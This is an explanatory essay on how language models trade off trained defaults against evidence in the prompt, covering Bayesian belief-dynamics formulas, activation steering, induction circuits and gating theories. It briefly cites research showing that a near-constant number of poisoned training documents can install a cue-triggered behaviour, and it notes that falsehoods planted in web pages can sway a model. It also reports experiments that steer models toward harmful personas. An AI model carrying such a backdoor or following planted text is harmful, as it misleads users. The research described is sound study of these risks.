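# Salience versus Training Frequency: What Decides Which Learned Behaviour a Language Model Shows

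## What it means for learned behaviours to compete

A large language model is a program that continues the text it is given, called a prompt. In training, the model learns many behaviours, such as recalling facts, translating, copying names from earlier in a passage, continuing lists and following instructions. These usually do not interfere with one another, but some prompts cue two of them at once. One much-studied example is "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland?" Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, built 62,992 prompts on this pattern by pairing countries with the wrong capitals. They call Warsaw the memorized answer and London the in-context answer.

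Training supports each answer in a different way. Almost all documents that name Poland's capital name Warsaw. But training text also contains many passages followed by questions whose right answer is stated in the passage, and learning to repeat the passage favours London. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so making London more likely makes Warsaw or some other word less likely. Competition between behaviours means only this shift in probability, which can happen without the model detecting a contradiction.

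A model should sometimes answer from its prompt and sometimes from what it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives an example from football. Argentina's men were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final, so a model whose training ended before that match has to take the newer result from its prompt. But repeating the prompt does harm when someone has planted a falsehood in a web page that the model reads. Which behaviour the model shows might depend on how often each occurred in training, how strongly the prompt cues it, or how recently the cue came, and most likely on some mixture of these.

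### From next-word prediction to an assistant

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To generate text, a program picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it, and predicts again.

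The probabilities come from weights, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network. During pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each prediction an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more likely. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not necessarily follow instructions in it. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a failure from early work with GPT in which the model was asked to translate "The small dog" into French but instead continued the sentence in English, saying that the dog crossed the road.

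Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses ranked by people or other models, and then on problems with checkable answers, rewarding the correct ones. All of this changes the same weights that pretraining set, so following instructions is one more learned behaviour added to a network that already has a strong tendency to continue whatever pattern is in its input.

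When a model runs, it can use only its weights and the text in its context window, which is the amount of text it can process at once, now hundreds of thousands of tokens or more. An application usually fills the window with several kinds of message. The system message comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions, while user messages contain what the person types. The network receives all of these as a single sequence, with labels showing who wrote each message. OpenAI (2024) specifies that the application, never the model, sets these labels.

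A model can learn in two ways. In-weights learning stores knowledge and habits in the weights through training. Through in-context learning, the model adapts to examples or statements in the prompt without changing its weights, and the effects vanish when the conversation ends. In-context learning typically uses demonstrations, which are worked examples of the behaviour to continue. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) formalise it in *A Survey on In-context Learning*. The model receives a query x, a list of candidate answers, and a context C that holds k demonstrations and perhaps an instruction, and it predicts the candidate with the highest score given C and x. Changing C can therefore change the prediction even though the scoring function stays the same.

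Researchers can distinguish in-context learning from in-weights learning by using tests that only one of them can solve. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) on handwritten characters with number labels. Each sequence showed eight character–label pairs and then one more character to label. The in-context test used characters absent from training and randomly reassigned the labels 0 and 1 each time, so the model could find the answer only in the sequence. The in-weights test kept the training labels but left the queried character out of the eight pairs, so the model had to rely on what its weights had stored. In most runs, gains on one test came with losses on the other. One model kept both abilities when the training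 data was skewed like natural language, with a few very common items and many rare ones.

Part of this competition happens during training. Errors drive the updates to the weights, and Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2024), in *Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks*, point out that a model which already gets the answer from its context makes few errors and so stores little. Conversely, *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) shows mathematically that, in a two-layer transformer, a memorised association weakens the training signal that would otherwise teach the model to copy from context. If a fraction f_r of the training queries involve rare tokens and a fraction f_v involve tokens that vary in form, memory alone can answer (1 − f_r)(1 − f_v) of them. With a tenth rare and a fifth variable, that is 72%,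 which leaves 28% for copying.

### Three quantities called frequency

Training frequency is how often a behaviour, fact or wording occurred in a model's training data. Yu and colleagues could count it directly because the Pythia models they studied learned from a public collection of 210 million documents. Most developers do not publish their data, so Fouilhé and colleagues, who wanted to compare 31 models, instead used word frequencies from a general corpus of web pages, Wikipedia and news. They acknowledge that the real training data may differ.

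Conditional frequency is the share of training texts containing a given cue that also contain the behaviour. It can differ sharply from the overall count. London appears far more often in English text than Bissau, yet nearly all texts that name the capital of Guinea-Bissau give Bissau. Because the model is trained to predict a word from the words before it, conditional frequency seems a more direct guide to what it will produce. The overall count still matters, because the model can learn little from a handful of texts, however consistent they are. Yu and colleagues also count co-occurrences, meaning documents that contain both the country and the city. This measure is closer to conditional frequency, but it still depends on how much text there is about the country, which is partly why China and Beijing rank near the top.

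Then there is repetition inside the prompt. Writing "London" eight times in a prompt adds nothing to its training frequency and leaves the weights alone. It is a property of the cue, and it belongs with salience. (Training data has a property that resembles it, which Chan and colleagues call burstiness: the tendency of an item to cluster within one stretch of text. Two data sets can contain a word equally often and differ entirely in how much it clusters.)

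### What makes a cue salient

Salience is how strongly a prompt marks a cue, through properties that the experimenter fixes before the test. Repetition is the easiest to set, since one only has to choose the number of copies. Position is where the cue stands: at the start, in the middle, under a heading. The distance from the cue to the end of the prompt has its own name, recency, because many claims concern it alone. ("Training recency" is a different matter, namely how late in training the model learned something.)

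Explicitness is how directly the prompt presents the cue. *AfriSyCo* (2026) varies it with pairs of sentences in which one mentions an answer ("A possible answer is …") and the other asserts it ("The correct answer is …"). For that pair, the assertive wording had an effect of 28.5 percentage points. The wordings were fixed before any model was tested, so nobody could redefine "explicit" to fit the results. Distinctiveness is how much the cue stands out from its surroundings. A false sentence about Poland stands out much more in a paragraph on plant cells than in a list of forty other sentences about capitals, and Fouilhé and colleagues used both kinds of filler text. Marked authority comes from labels such as the system role. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command" for deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation, and a label gets its force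 when a developer trains the model to respect such a ranking.

These properties need to be fixed beforehand so that a result can count against a claim about them. Suppose someone claims that the more salient cue wins, but identifies the salient cue after each trial as the one the model followed. They would say the false sentence was more salient if the model answered London, and the word "Poland" if it answered Warsaw. Because the claim fits any answer, it can't predict which one the model will give.

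When the measure of salience is fixed in advance, the claim can fail, and sometimes it does. Fouilhé and colleagues placed a 128-token passage about plant-cell biology either before the false statement, leaving the statement next to the question, or between the statement and the question. If nearness meant strength, the adjacent statement should have done better. In Pythia-2.8B, a mid-sized open research model, the prompt's city came out ahead in 92.5% of cases with the passage in between and in only 40.7% with the statement adjacent. A defender of salience could reply that isolating a sentence emphasises it, but that is a new hypothesis and needs its own test. It would also be hard to reconcile with the results for many of the Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, in which the same intervening passage weakened the prompt's answer.

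### Odds and log odds

Percentages are awkward for comparing influences, and much of the research uses log odds instead. The odds of one outcome against another are the ratio of their probabilities, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The log odds are zero when the two outcomes are equally likely, positive when the first is more likely, and negative when the second is more likely.

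Jurafsky and Martin give a toy case with four possible words after "So long and thanks for". The network's raw scores, known as logits, are 1.2 for "all" and 0.9 for "the". A function named softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 0.44 and 0.33. The odds of "all" against "the" are thus about 1.35 to 1 (before rounding). Because both probabilities have the same divisor, it cancels:

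log [P(all) / P(the)] = 1.2 − 0.9 = 0.3

The difference between two logits, in other words, *is* the log odds, which makes the quantity easy to read off a model.

The log-odds scale also makes it easier to compare effects near 0% or 100% with effects in the middle. With two possible answers, adding 1 to the log odds raises an answer's probability from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. The first change is about seven times as large as the second in percentage points, although both are the same size in log odds. This is one reason formulas for combining a trained default with the evidence in a prompt use log odds.

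A lead of 0.3 is small. A program that samples from the probabilities will still write "the" a third of the time, while one that always takes the top word (greedy decoding) will never write it. The model is the same in both cases, but a count of outputs would make it appear to favour the top word far more strongly under greedy decoding.

### How a conflict experiment works

The experimenter writes prompts in which two behaviours lead to different, recognisable answers. They then hold one influence fixed, vary the other, and count how often each answer appears. For facts, the usual measure is the context-following rate, which is the share of conflict trials in which the model gives the prompt's answer instead of the remembered one.

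*Are These Programmers Ripe Enough to Eat?* (2026) varies two influences in one design. Its prompts supply a new meaning for a familiar word, and the model then translates a sentence in which either meaning would fit. The words range from common to rare, and the supplied meaning comes in five frames, that is, five ways of presenting it. Across nine models, 79.6% of responses used the supplied meaning and 17.3% the familiar one, with the remainder using both or neither. The rate was 76.1% for common words against 83.1% for rare ones, and it ran from 63.4% in one frame to 87.9% in another. Converted from these raw rates, the gap between common and rare words is about 0.4 in log odds and the gap between frames about 1.4. (The paper's own estimate for word frequency is higher, an odds ratio of 2.42, or roughly 0.9.)

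The experiment shows that framing and word frequency each have an effect while the other varies independently. It does not show that framing matters more than frequency, because the size of each gap depends on how widely the experimenters spread the values, and there is no standard for how many steps of word rarity equal one change of frame.

Researchers also have to choose how to count which answer wins. Fouilhé and colleagues scored each trial twice, once by letting the model write up to ten tokens and searching them for either city, and once by comparing the probabilities the model gave the two cities. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.98 for how often the memorised answer won and 0.73 for how often the prompt's answer won. The second correlation was lower mainly because a model that writes freely sometimes names a third city.

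Two behaviours also compete only if the model has learned both. If a model never stored a fact, repeating the prompt shows no preference for context over memory. Fouilhé and colleagues therefore first asked every question without the false statement. When asked who wrote a book, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters recalled nothing, so they repeated the prompt on that topic because they lacked the fact, not because they favoured context.

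Repeating a sentence in a prompt introduces confounds. If the sentence about London takes seven tokens and the experimenter writes it eight times instead of once, the prompt becomes 49 tokens longer, the first copy sits 49 tokens further from the question, and the text now contains a pattern that the model may continue regardless of what the sentence says. Any of these differences could explain a change in the answer. *When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) shows that such confounds can be badly misleading. Wang opened each prompt with up to thirty copies of a noun and measured the noun's probability at two places. Directly after the copies, the probability rose with their number and levelled off at around twenty. Inside a fresh sentence after the same copies, it rose and then fell. In Qwen2.5-14B, it peaked there at 0.223 with three copies and was down to 0.065 with thirty.

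Wang reports a decline in all thirteen models, but the main measure compares each word's peak with its value at thirty copies, so it cannot be negative. The averaged curves are safer evidence, and twelve of the thirteen began to fall before thirty copies. The prompts contained no rival fact, so they show how repetition and position interact, but not how either affects the output when facts conflict. The obvious remedy is to keep the last copy in place and replace the others with neutral text of the same length, though the plant-cell passage suggests that such text may not be neutral.

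Training frequency is harder to isolate than anything in the prompt. An experimenter can easily rewrite a prompt but cannot retrain a large model for every trial, so most evidence about frequency in large models is correlational. For example, countries that appear often in text also differ from obscure ones in how many other facts the model has stored about them, among other things. Experimenters can control frequency in small models because they compose the training data, but it is an open question how far the results carry over to networks thousands of times larger. Even in small models, changing another variable can change frequency too. When Chan and colleagues raised the number of character classes from 100 to 1,600, each class became rarer, so they had to compare models at equal numbers of exposures per class to show that rarity alone did not explain the slower in-weights learning.

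## How a trained default and the evidence in a prompt combine

Researchers have used Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to describe how a prompt affects a language model. In this account, training gives the model prior odds between two behaviours, and the prompt multiplies those odds. Suppose the odds that a model answers in a certain persona are 1 to 50, and each demonstration in the prompt is three times as likely under the persona as under the model's usual manner. Three demonstrations bring the odds to 27 to 50, and a fourth brings them to 81 to 50. Multiplying odds is the same as adding log odds, which here start at about −3.9, rise by about 1.1 with each demonstration, and pass zero, which is even odds, at the fourth.

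Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed a reason why a network trained only to predict text might behave like this. They imagine that each pretraining document's author first picks a hidden concept, such as the layout of a short biography in which nationality follows name, and then writes text that fits it. A network that predicts such documents well must infer the concept from the words so far, and it can do the same with a prompt. When a prompt gives "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the continuation.

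In this theory, a concept's prior is the share of training documents that came from it, so training frequency sets the starting odds. Xie and colleagues prove that, if the concepts differ enough, each further example shrinks a wrong concept's weight relative to the right one by a roughly constant factor. Enough examples therefore override even a very strong default, as long as the right concept's prior is above zero. The proof assumes that the network has learned the training distribution exactly and that the text comes from hidden Markov models, which are far simpler than human writers.

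### The belief-dynamics formula

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned the account into a formula with four adjustable numbers. Call the prompted behaviour c and the alternative c′. In log odds, Bayes' rule is

log [P(c | prompt) / P(c′ | prompt)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(prompt | c) / P(prompt | c′)]

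The first term on the right is the prior log odds, b, which is negative when the model avoids the behaviour by default. The second term is the evidence. In the persona experiments every demonstration fits c, so each one counts as a mistake under c′. If every mistake added the same amount of evidence, the total would grow in proportion to N, the number of demonstrations.

In practice each further demonstration tends to help less than the one before. Bigelow and colleagues follow earlier measurements in which the gain from the nth demonstration is A/n^α. Adding up the gains from the first to the Nth gives approximately

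A/(1 − α) × N^(1−α) = γN^(1−α)

Here γ sets the strength of the evidence, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the returns from additional demonstrations diminish. At α = 0, every demonstration adds the same amount of evidence. Bayes' rule does not require a positive α when the demonstrations are independent, so α is an empirical correction.

The last term covers activation steering, in which an experimenter leaves the prompt alone and changes the network's activations, the numbers it computes while it runs. To build a steering vector, Bigelow and colleagues recorded the activations at the end of texts that showed the behaviour and of texts that showed its opposite, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added m times this vector at one layer of the network. Suppose the network represents the behaviour as a direction d in the space of activations, and a linear readout along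 that direction gives the log odds. Adding m·d then raises the log odds by m times the squared length of d, whatever the prompt contains. Real steering vectors match d only roughly, so a fitted constant, a, stands in for the squared length:

log odds = a·m + b + γN^(1−α)

P(c | prompt) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

The second line is the logistic function, which converts log odds into a probability. (The first line is the paper's equation 9. The signs printed in its equation 5 do not match, and would make demonstrations lower the probability.) Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover point:

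N* = [−(a·m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))

This applies only while a·m + b is negative. Otherwise the behaviour is already at least as likely as its rival without any demonstrations.

### A worked example

Take γ = 1, α = 0.5 and no steering, so that the log odds are b + √N.

| Demonstrations (N) | Log odds, b = −4 | Probability | Log odds, b = −6 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | 0.02 | −6 | 0.002 |
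| 4 | −2 | 0.12 | −4 | 0.02 |
| 9 | −1 | 0.27 | −3 | 0.05 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.50 | −2 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 1 | 0.73 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 36 | 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 49 | 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.73 |

With b = −4 the crossover comes at 16 demonstrations, and with b = −6 it comes at 36. The second default is 50% stronger in log odds but takes more than twice as many demonstrations to overturn. Steering that adds 2 to the log odds lowers the crossover from 36 to 16 in the second case, which is 20 fewer demonstrations, but from 16 to 4 in the first, which is only 12 fewer.

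Behaviour can look stable while the log odds are moving steadily. With b = −4, the first four demonstrations move the log odds halfway to the crossover but raise the probability of the prompted answer only from 2% to 12%. A program that always picks the more likely answer would not show even this increase. It would give the default answer at 15 demonstrations and the prompted one at 17, so a tester who stopped at nine would see no change.

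When the program samples from the probabilities instead, how abruptly the behaviour changes depends on the sizes of b and γ. In the table, the probability climbs fairly gradually, from 27% to 73% over sixteen additional demonstrations. Tripling both numbers, to b = −12 and γ = 3, leaves the crossover at 16 demonstrations but makes the probability 5% with nine demonstrations and 95% with 25. A tester therefore cannot tell from the crossover point alone how much warning to expect.

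### How well the formula predicts

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on five sets of 1,000 statements, one for each of five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The prompt asks whether the model would say a given statement, and the persona's answer is Yes for half of the statements and No for the other half. They gave Llama-3.1-8B between 0 and 128 answered examples at 29 steering strengths and averaged the probability of the persona's answer over 100 random sequences. This produced 725 averages per set, which the formula had to fit with four numbers.

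To check the predictions, they repeatedly left out two or three neighbouring steering strengths, fitted the formula to the rest and predicted the missing results. Predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98, and predicted and measured crossover points at 0.97. The corresponding correlations were 0.98 and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and both were 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, the formula also did well on a task with deliberately swapped sentiment labels (0.96) and somewhat less well on traits that the model shows readily by default (0.87).

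The data used to fit the formula already included each behaviour and each number of demonstrations, so only the steering strength was new in these tests. The correlations therefore don't show that the formula could predict the crossover for a behaviour nobody had measured. Many of the averages also lie near 0 or 1, where any S-shaped curve with the right crossover will fit well. And a correlation can be close to 1 even if every predicted crossover is too high by the same factor.

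A good fit is also weak evidence for the Bayesian reading. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) compared a Bayesian formula with three formulas not derived from Bayes' rule, using small transformers they had trained. All four fitted the complete data about equally well, with typical errors of 2.7% or 2.8% of the average probability. But when fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, the Bayesian formula predicted the rest better, with an error of 4.9% against 6.2% to 11.4% for the others. In their version the evidence grows linearly with N, so the Bayesian idea does not depend on one form of diminishing returns.

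The belief-dynamics formula also covers only choices between two behaviours. The swapped-label task had three labels, but the measure was just the probability of the swapped one. Most tests used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The correlation was again 0.98 in the one larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, though this model adopted the personas after only a few examples.

### Steering as a shift of the prior

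Because a·m is the same for every prompt, it works like a change in b, and Bigelow and colleagues describe steering as altering the prior. Their results fit this description at moderate strengths. But beyond a strength of about 3 for the first three personas and 1.5 for the other two, answers drifted towards an even split between Yes and No, even after many demonstrations. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) derives a different limit for an idealised model, in which extreme steering puts all the probability on the tokens it favours most. The drift towards an even split suggests that strong vectors disrupt the network's processing, which a very firm prior would not do.

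Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, tested how a steered belief responds to new evidence. They gave models a record of coin flips, used a vector to steer the prediction towards heads or tails, and then added sixteen more flips. A vector applied throughout acts as a fixed offset, as the formula requires. When they applied it only once, at the last few positions of the record, the new flips erased most of its effect. At most 12% of the effect survived in Llama-3.1-8B and 24% in Qwen3-8B, compared with a little over 40% of the effect of real flips. The loss came from the new evidence rather than the extra distance, since a neutral passage of the same length left the steered prediction in place.

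In the formula, evidence can outweigh a prior, but the prior remains in the sum. A single write in those two models behaves differently, so steering can be described as a prior only when it continues while the model reads the evidence. This contrast did not hold in a third model, Qwen3.8-27B, where the written belief lasted about as well as a natural one.

### What counts as evidence

The formula reduces the evidence in a prompt to a count. Coin flips are a good test of this because the correct prediction is known. Someone who starts with no preference and sees k heads in n flips should put the chance of heads next at (k + 1)/(n + 2). Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that every model they tested began with a bias towards heads. Stating the coin's true bias in the prompt barely changed the base models' predictions, which stayed at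 about 60% to 80% heads. Showing them flips worked better. Three flips helped considerably, but a hundred did not remove the error, most of which Gupta and colleagues attribute to poor priors rather than faulty updating. Models did less well in *BayesBench* (2026), which presents one flip per conversational turn. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones often became far too confident.

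The weight of the same evidence can also depend on its form. A list of 64 flips and a sentence giving the totals are equally informative about the coin. Li and colleagues measured how many new flips each was worth when a model revised its estimate. Across nine models of 8 to 397 billion parameters, the list was worth 20 to 53 flips and the totals 9 to 151. The effect of the evidence also depended on the question. In Llama-3.1-8B, the list strongly affected the prediction of the next flip but barely changed the estimate of heads in the next hundred, while a stated rate did the reverse. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote out the counts, both forms were worth 58 to 67 flips. A value of γ fitted to one format and one question may therefore be wrong for another.

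The formula also makes the stricter prediction that, if N is fixed, shuffling the demonstrations should leave the probability unchanged, because it does not depend on their positions. This holds even with diminishing returns, since the tenth demonstration adds less than the first whichever demonstration it happens to be. Order would matter if a model discounted older evidence. If each step back in the prompt cut a demonstration's weight by a tenth, even an endless series would carry only as much weight as ten undiscounted ones, and no number of demonstrations could override a strong enough default. The persona experiments could not have revealed an effect of order, because every demonstration pointed the same way and the researchers averaged over random sequences.

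Exact Bayesian prediction also ignores order when order carries no information about the task. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement, that a model's average prediction should stay the same as it fills in missing data with its own predictions. Models met this requirement over short sequences but not longer ones, and the paper concludes that in-context learning is not Bayesian. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, reply that a model can break such rules and still predict almost as well as a Bayesian one. They prove that the average extra loss from using one arbitrary order equals the extra loss that remains after averaging the predictions over all orders, plus a non-negative penalty for depending on order. After 256 binary symbols, the total extra loss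 for Qwen2.5-7B was only 0.02 bits per prediction.

That small loss limits how much order can matter in this task, though symbols are an easy case when they have no strong default to overcome. But models often change their answers when the same examples are reordered (the evidence is in the later section on order and recency), so the formula can at best describe an average over orders.

### Inference or copying

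A behaviour can become more likely with more demonstrations without the model inferring any hidden concept. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, suggested that much in-context learning comes from a copying circuit. The circuit uses attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in the text. One head adds information to each token about the token before it. A second, the induction head, uses this information to find what followed the current token earlier and makes it more likely to come next. For example, if B followed A before, the network predicts B after the next A.

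The dispute between the two readings has centred on a task from *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers arranged sixteen words on a 4 × 4 grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the sequence of words visited by a random walk between neighbours. The model learned to predict valid next steps, and its internal representations of the words came to form a map of the grid. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model learns the structure and then uses it to predict.

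Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, reproduced the result and suggested a simpler explanation, that the model repeats earlier word pairs. This is always correct because any two adjacent words in a walk are neighbours. Disabling the 32 heads strongest at induction, out of the model's 1,024, cut accuracy from about 90% to 40%, whereas disabling 32 random heads left it at about 85%. The map could be a by-product, because each word's representation picks up a trace of the previous word, which is always a neighbour, and mixing random vectors in this way is enough to produce a grid. But Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the three dimensions that held most of the map, and accuracy fell from 89% to 70%. Removing three random dimensions had no such effect, so the model seems to rely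 partly on the map.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) mixed walks from the grid with walks around a ring of sixteen words and fitted a version of the belief-dynamics formula. The fitted b was lower for the grid, which takes 96 bits to describe, than for the ring, which takes 64. They interpret this as a prior against complex structures, which copying would not produce. The inference is shaky because a walk of a given length repeats each of the ring's 16 links more often than each of the grid's 24, so a copying circuit might also learn the ring sooner. In one of their two vocabulary conditions, the baseline for b also hit the lower limit set for the fit.

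Their steering experiment is stronger evidence for inference. They took the average difference between activations after grid walks and after ring walks, and added it to the activations during new ring walks. At the highest strength, this moved predictions 45% of the way towards those of a grid walk, while control vectors moved them 2% or less. They used the same vector whatever the current word was, so it can't simply have listed each word's neighbours. It had much less effect on links that the model had not seen in the walk, as one would expect if the predictions came partly from copying. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that inference and copying operate together.

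Sahin, Feucht and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a one-billion-parameter model normally and another in which tokens predictable by copying, 32% of the total, contributed nothing to the training updates. The second model was 66% less accurate at repeating random sequences, but it could still learn from demonstrations in tasks such as naming a country's capital. When the demonstrations never contained the answer, it beat the ordinary model on 26 of the 28 tasks that showed a statistically significant difference.

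Literal copying cannot explain much of the persona results either. The persona answers Yes to half the statements and No to the other half, so a model that repeated the latest answer would be right only about half the time. To do better, a model has to relate the new statement to the earlier ones. It might infer a persona or retrieve the answers to similar statements, and either process could produce the same S-shaped curve.

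### What the fitted default stands for

Bigelow and colleagues estimate b from the same behaviour that the formula describes, not from how often a persona occurs in training text. In the theory of Xie and colleagues, b would be the logarithm of the ratio between two such frequencies. Arora and colleagues could check this in their small models, which were trained on equal amounts of text from five artificial generators. The fitted priors were noisy but roughly equal, as the theory predicts. But because the frequencies were all the same, the test cannot show that b rises as a behaviour becomes more common.

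Post-training also changes b. Arora and colleagues compared the base and assistant versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that post-training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made that behaviour harder to learn from demonstrations. A fitted b of −6 could therefore describe either a behaviour that was rare in the pretraining text or a common one that developers later suppressed.

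## How training frequency sets the default behaviour

In Xie and colleagues' theory, a behaviour's prior log odds come from how often it occurred in pretraining. But overall frequency and conditional frequency can give very different log odds.

Suppose a model learns from a million documents. A cue appears in 1,000 of them, and 950 of those also show behaviour B, which occurs nowhere else. B's overall frequency is just under 0.1% (log odds of about −7), but its conditional frequency given the cue is 95% (about +2.9). Doubling the corpus with documents that contain neither the cue nor B halves the overall frequency and leaves the conditional frequency at 95%. Adding instead 1,000 documents that contain the cue without B barely changes the overall frequency but halves the conditional frequency to 47.5%.

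Next-word prediction should bring the model closer to the 95% than to the 0.1%. In line with this, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that roughly the same number of documents can install a behaviour triggered by a cue, however large the training corpus is.

Small counts are less reliable, so one standard estimator adds half an observation to every possible outcome before calculating the share. With two outcomes, the estimate is 95.0% for 950 cases out of 1,000, 92.9% for 19 out of 20, and 75% for a single document that shows B.

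Real prompts also contain many possible cues. If 100 of the 1,000 documents contain a second cue, and only 60 of those show B, the conditional frequency of B is 60% given both cues and 98.9% given the first cue without the second. Most prompts have no exact match in the training text. Anyone calculating a conditional frequency therefore has to decide which features of the prompt to count, and there may be no obvious right choice.

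### Two predictors and a gate

Conditional frequency describes what the weights would predict without help from the prompt. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*, propose a theory of when a model relies on its weights and when it relies on the prompt. (Bryan Chan led this work, while Stephanie Chan led the earlier experiments with handwritten characters.)

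In their simplified task, each example shows several items with labels and then one more item, the query, to label. The theory has two predictors. The in-weight predictor looks only at the query and keeps a separate record of the labels seen with each item in training. The in-context predictor looks for items in the prompt that resemble the query and averages their labels, giving more weight to closer matches. A gate, α, then mixes the two:

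prediction = α × (in-weight prediction) + (1 − α) × (in-context prediction)

The gate can take a different value between 0 and 1 for every input. Its best setting depends on which predictor makes smaller errors, measured here by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If there are C possible labels and the query appeared N times in training, the in-weight predictor's avoidable loss is roughly

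(C − 1)/2 × (log N)/N

With ten labels, this comes to about 1.0 after ten sightings, 0.21 after 100, 0.03 after 1,000 and 0.004 after 10,000. More training doesn't help the in-context predictor in the same way, because irrelevant labels in the prompt always distort its average. With eight labelled items and the settings from Chan, Chen and colleagues' illustration, its loss cannot fall below about 0.03 if one label is irrelevant, or about 0.13 if four are. If the training labels are noise-free, the weights should therefore become the better source after roughly 1,100 sightings with one irrelevant label, or 200 with four.

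Every training example is new the first time it is used, so the loss on it measures how well each predictor does on new data. Chan, Chen and colleagues prove that a standard gradient method, which adjusts the gate after each example according to which predictor had the lower loss, does almost as well on average as the best fixed setting chosen in hindsight. The gate moves towards the weights for frequent items and towards the prompt for rare ones. As training continues, rare items will also have appeared more times, so the use of context can fade.

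A transformer has no separate modules like these, so the theory needs testing on real networks. Chan, Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on five common classes, which made up 90% of the examples, and five rare ones. They shifted the labels in the test so that only the prompt gave the right answer. As the training set grew from 64 examples to about a million, the transformer stopped following the prompt, and it stopped sooner for the common classes. At intermediate sizes, it could use both the prompt and what it had learned in training. With 95 rare classes instead of five, its use of the prompt lasted to larger training sets but still faded.

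When they doubled the noise in the items, however, the use of context never faded, because noisy items are harder to memorise. They conclude that the fading depends on how well the weights can learn an item, which depends partly on frequency. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in models trained on books and Wikipedia. Early in training, the surrounding sentence helped these models represent a word as a noun or an adjective. This benefit shrank as training went on, faster for frequent words than for rare ones.

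Chan, Chen and colleagues also ran a small test of the theory on Gemini Nano 1, a commercial language model with 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on eight questions about where people live, one of which paired Kaitlyn with Kingston. When a prompt said that Kaitlyn lived in an invented city called Kjheergg, the original model always repeated the invented city. The fine-tuned model sometimes gave the memorised city instead, and the memorised answer became more probable even when the model did not give it. Eight facts are enough to show the direction of the effect, but not how it grows with frequency.

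The gate mixes probabilities, whereas the belief-dynamics formula adds log odds, which could matter in practice. If α stayed at 0.9 and the weights gave the prompted answer no probability, that answer's probability could never exceed 10%, even after a thousand demonstrations. The gate may depend on the whole prompt, so demonstrations could lower α, but the theory has no formula for how much each one would lower it.

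### Fit against complexity

The gating theory compares only the errors of the two predictors. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) also considers how complicated a strategy is to learn. In one of the paper's tasks, a transformer sees a sequence of balls drawn from one of D urns, each with its own proportions of colours, and predicts the next ball.

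A memorising strategy stores the proportions of all D urns, uses the draws in the prompt to judge which urn they came from, and predicts from the stored proportions. A generalising strategy stores no urns and estimates the proportions from the draws. The memorising strategy predicts better for urns in the training set and worse for new ones.

Wurgaft and colleagues give the log odds of the memorising strategy against the generalising one as

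log odds = γN^(1−α) × ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

N is now the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising strategy's loss is on the training data. The last term penalises the memorising strategy's extra complexity, which the researchers estimate by compressing the code and data that each strategy needs. They fit α, β and γ to the transformer's predictions (this α is unrelated to the gate). The formula has nearly the same shape as the belief-dynamics formula, with training steps in place of demonstrations and the complexity penalty in place of the prior log odds.

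Early in training the penalty dominates, so the network generalises. Later the better fit of the memorising strategy can outweigh the penalty. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of steps at which this happens:

N* = [ΔK(D)^β / (γΔL(D))]^(1/(1−α))

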